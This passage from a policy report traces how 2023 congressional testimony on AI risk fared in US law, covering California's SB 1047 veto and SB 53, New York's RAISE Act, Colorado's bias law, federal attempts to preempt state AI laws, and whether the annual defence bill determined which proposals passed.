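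In July 2023, two months before Alstott testified, Senator Ed Markey introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would have required DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar proposed mandatory screening again in 2026. Congress passed neither bill, so the closest measure to Alstott's recommendation was the White House's rules for recipients of federal research money.

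### What the states required

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. California's first attempt, SB 1047, was closer to RAND's plan than any bill in Congress. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to secure those models, build in a way to shut them down, hire independent auditors and withhold any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check any customer, American or foreign, who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

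California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the compute thresholds that Matheny and Alstott proposed.

Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of academics, and in September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53. It took effect in January 2026 and keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers above the threshold with annual revenue over $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law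 also protects employees who report dangers and sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster.

California's SB 53 covers incident reporting, Murdick's main tool in 2023, and public computing, which Shahin Farshchi had asked Congress to fund. This overlap is weak evidence of the witnesses' influence, since Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, credited the academics' report. The law also doesn't require an independent test or let any official stop a release, the parts of RAND's plan that would have mattered most in a dangerous case.

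New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act. That version prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models distilled from larger ones, which most compute thresholds miss. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the final version follows California's law much more closely. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The main duties begin in January 2027.

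Zoe Lofgren had preferred registration to licensing in 2023. New York's experience will show whether an office can learn much from registration. The state can already compare companies' conduct with their public safety plans, but it can't use the register to block a model's release.

States have been less steady in protecting people from biased systems, which was Alexandra Reeve Givens's first priority. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that required assessments of a system's effects in high-risk uses such as hiring. In May 2026 it replaced the law with one based on notices to the public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy organisation, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Congress has not passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Givens recommended as a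 model.

### Attempts to override state laws

Technology companies complained that different state laws would be expensive to follow, and Republicans in Congress tried to replace them with a federal ban on state regulation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban from a tax and spending bill. Republicans tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The president supported the proposal, but negotiators left it out of the 2026 defence bill after members of both parties objected, according to MeriTalk.

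Days later, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. A president can't overturn a state law by order, so the courts or Congress would have to do it. The administration also pressured legislators directly. A Utah bill sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, used the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and would have required safety plans and incident reports. It died in February 2026 after the White House wrote that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

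Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 would have codified existing federal programmes in exchange for overriding state laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from adding duties on those developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

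Those are also the parts of the 2023 testimony that had the most success in the states, so the bill's effect depends on how strong the federal duties are. Trahan proposed a compromise on 19 November. Her version would keep any state law that protects people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies would then still face different rules in different states, which they had hoped to avoid. Somebody would also have to decide which of two laws is more protective, which is hard when one requires an audit and the other a faster incident report.

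Obernolte questioned Matheny, Murdick and Chowdhury at the House science committee's hearing in June 2023, where all three supported outside testing. His bill came three years later, after California had passed legislation and several AI companies had asked for federal rules. The testimony may have influenced his bill, but his attendance at the hearing isn't evidence that it did.

### Did the defence bill decide what passed?

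One explanation for this record is that proposals passed if they fitted into the annual defence bill and failed if they needed a new regulator. Much of the table supports this explanation. Rules on Pentagon testing, training and contracts passed, while Romney's proposed review office did not reach a committee vote.

The explanation fits several other cases poorly. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would use an existing department, and it stalled too. Chip priority for American buyers and the ban on state AI laws both came close to inclusion in the 2026 defence bill before negotiators dropped them. Congress can also legislate on AI outside the defence bill. In April 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and has the existing Federal Trade Commission enforce its rules for websites.

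Congress has also used the defence bill to regulate private companies when the subject was China. The 2026 act includes the COINS Act, which restricts private American investment in Chinese AI, chips and supercomputers. It authorises $150 million a year for two years to administer the restrictions, about nine times what the Treasury had requested for such work in 2024. The Treasury's existing rules on these investments already use compute thresholds.

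Opposition explains which proposals became law better than the type of bill does. Few people objected to safer military software or to a ban on DeepSeek at the Pentagon. Developers and chipmakers had much more to lose from tests, vetoes and sales restrictions, and from 2025 the White House opposed most new duties on them. Uncontroversial proposals could reliably become law through the defence bill, but those that the president or a large part of Congress wanted to stop could still fail there.

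Matheny wanted to use federal contracts to set rules that would also reach cloud providers' other customers. A rule in Pentagon contracts needs no new regulator, and section 1513 shows that Congress is willing to write such a rule. But Congress used the contracts to protect only the Pentagon's own systems.
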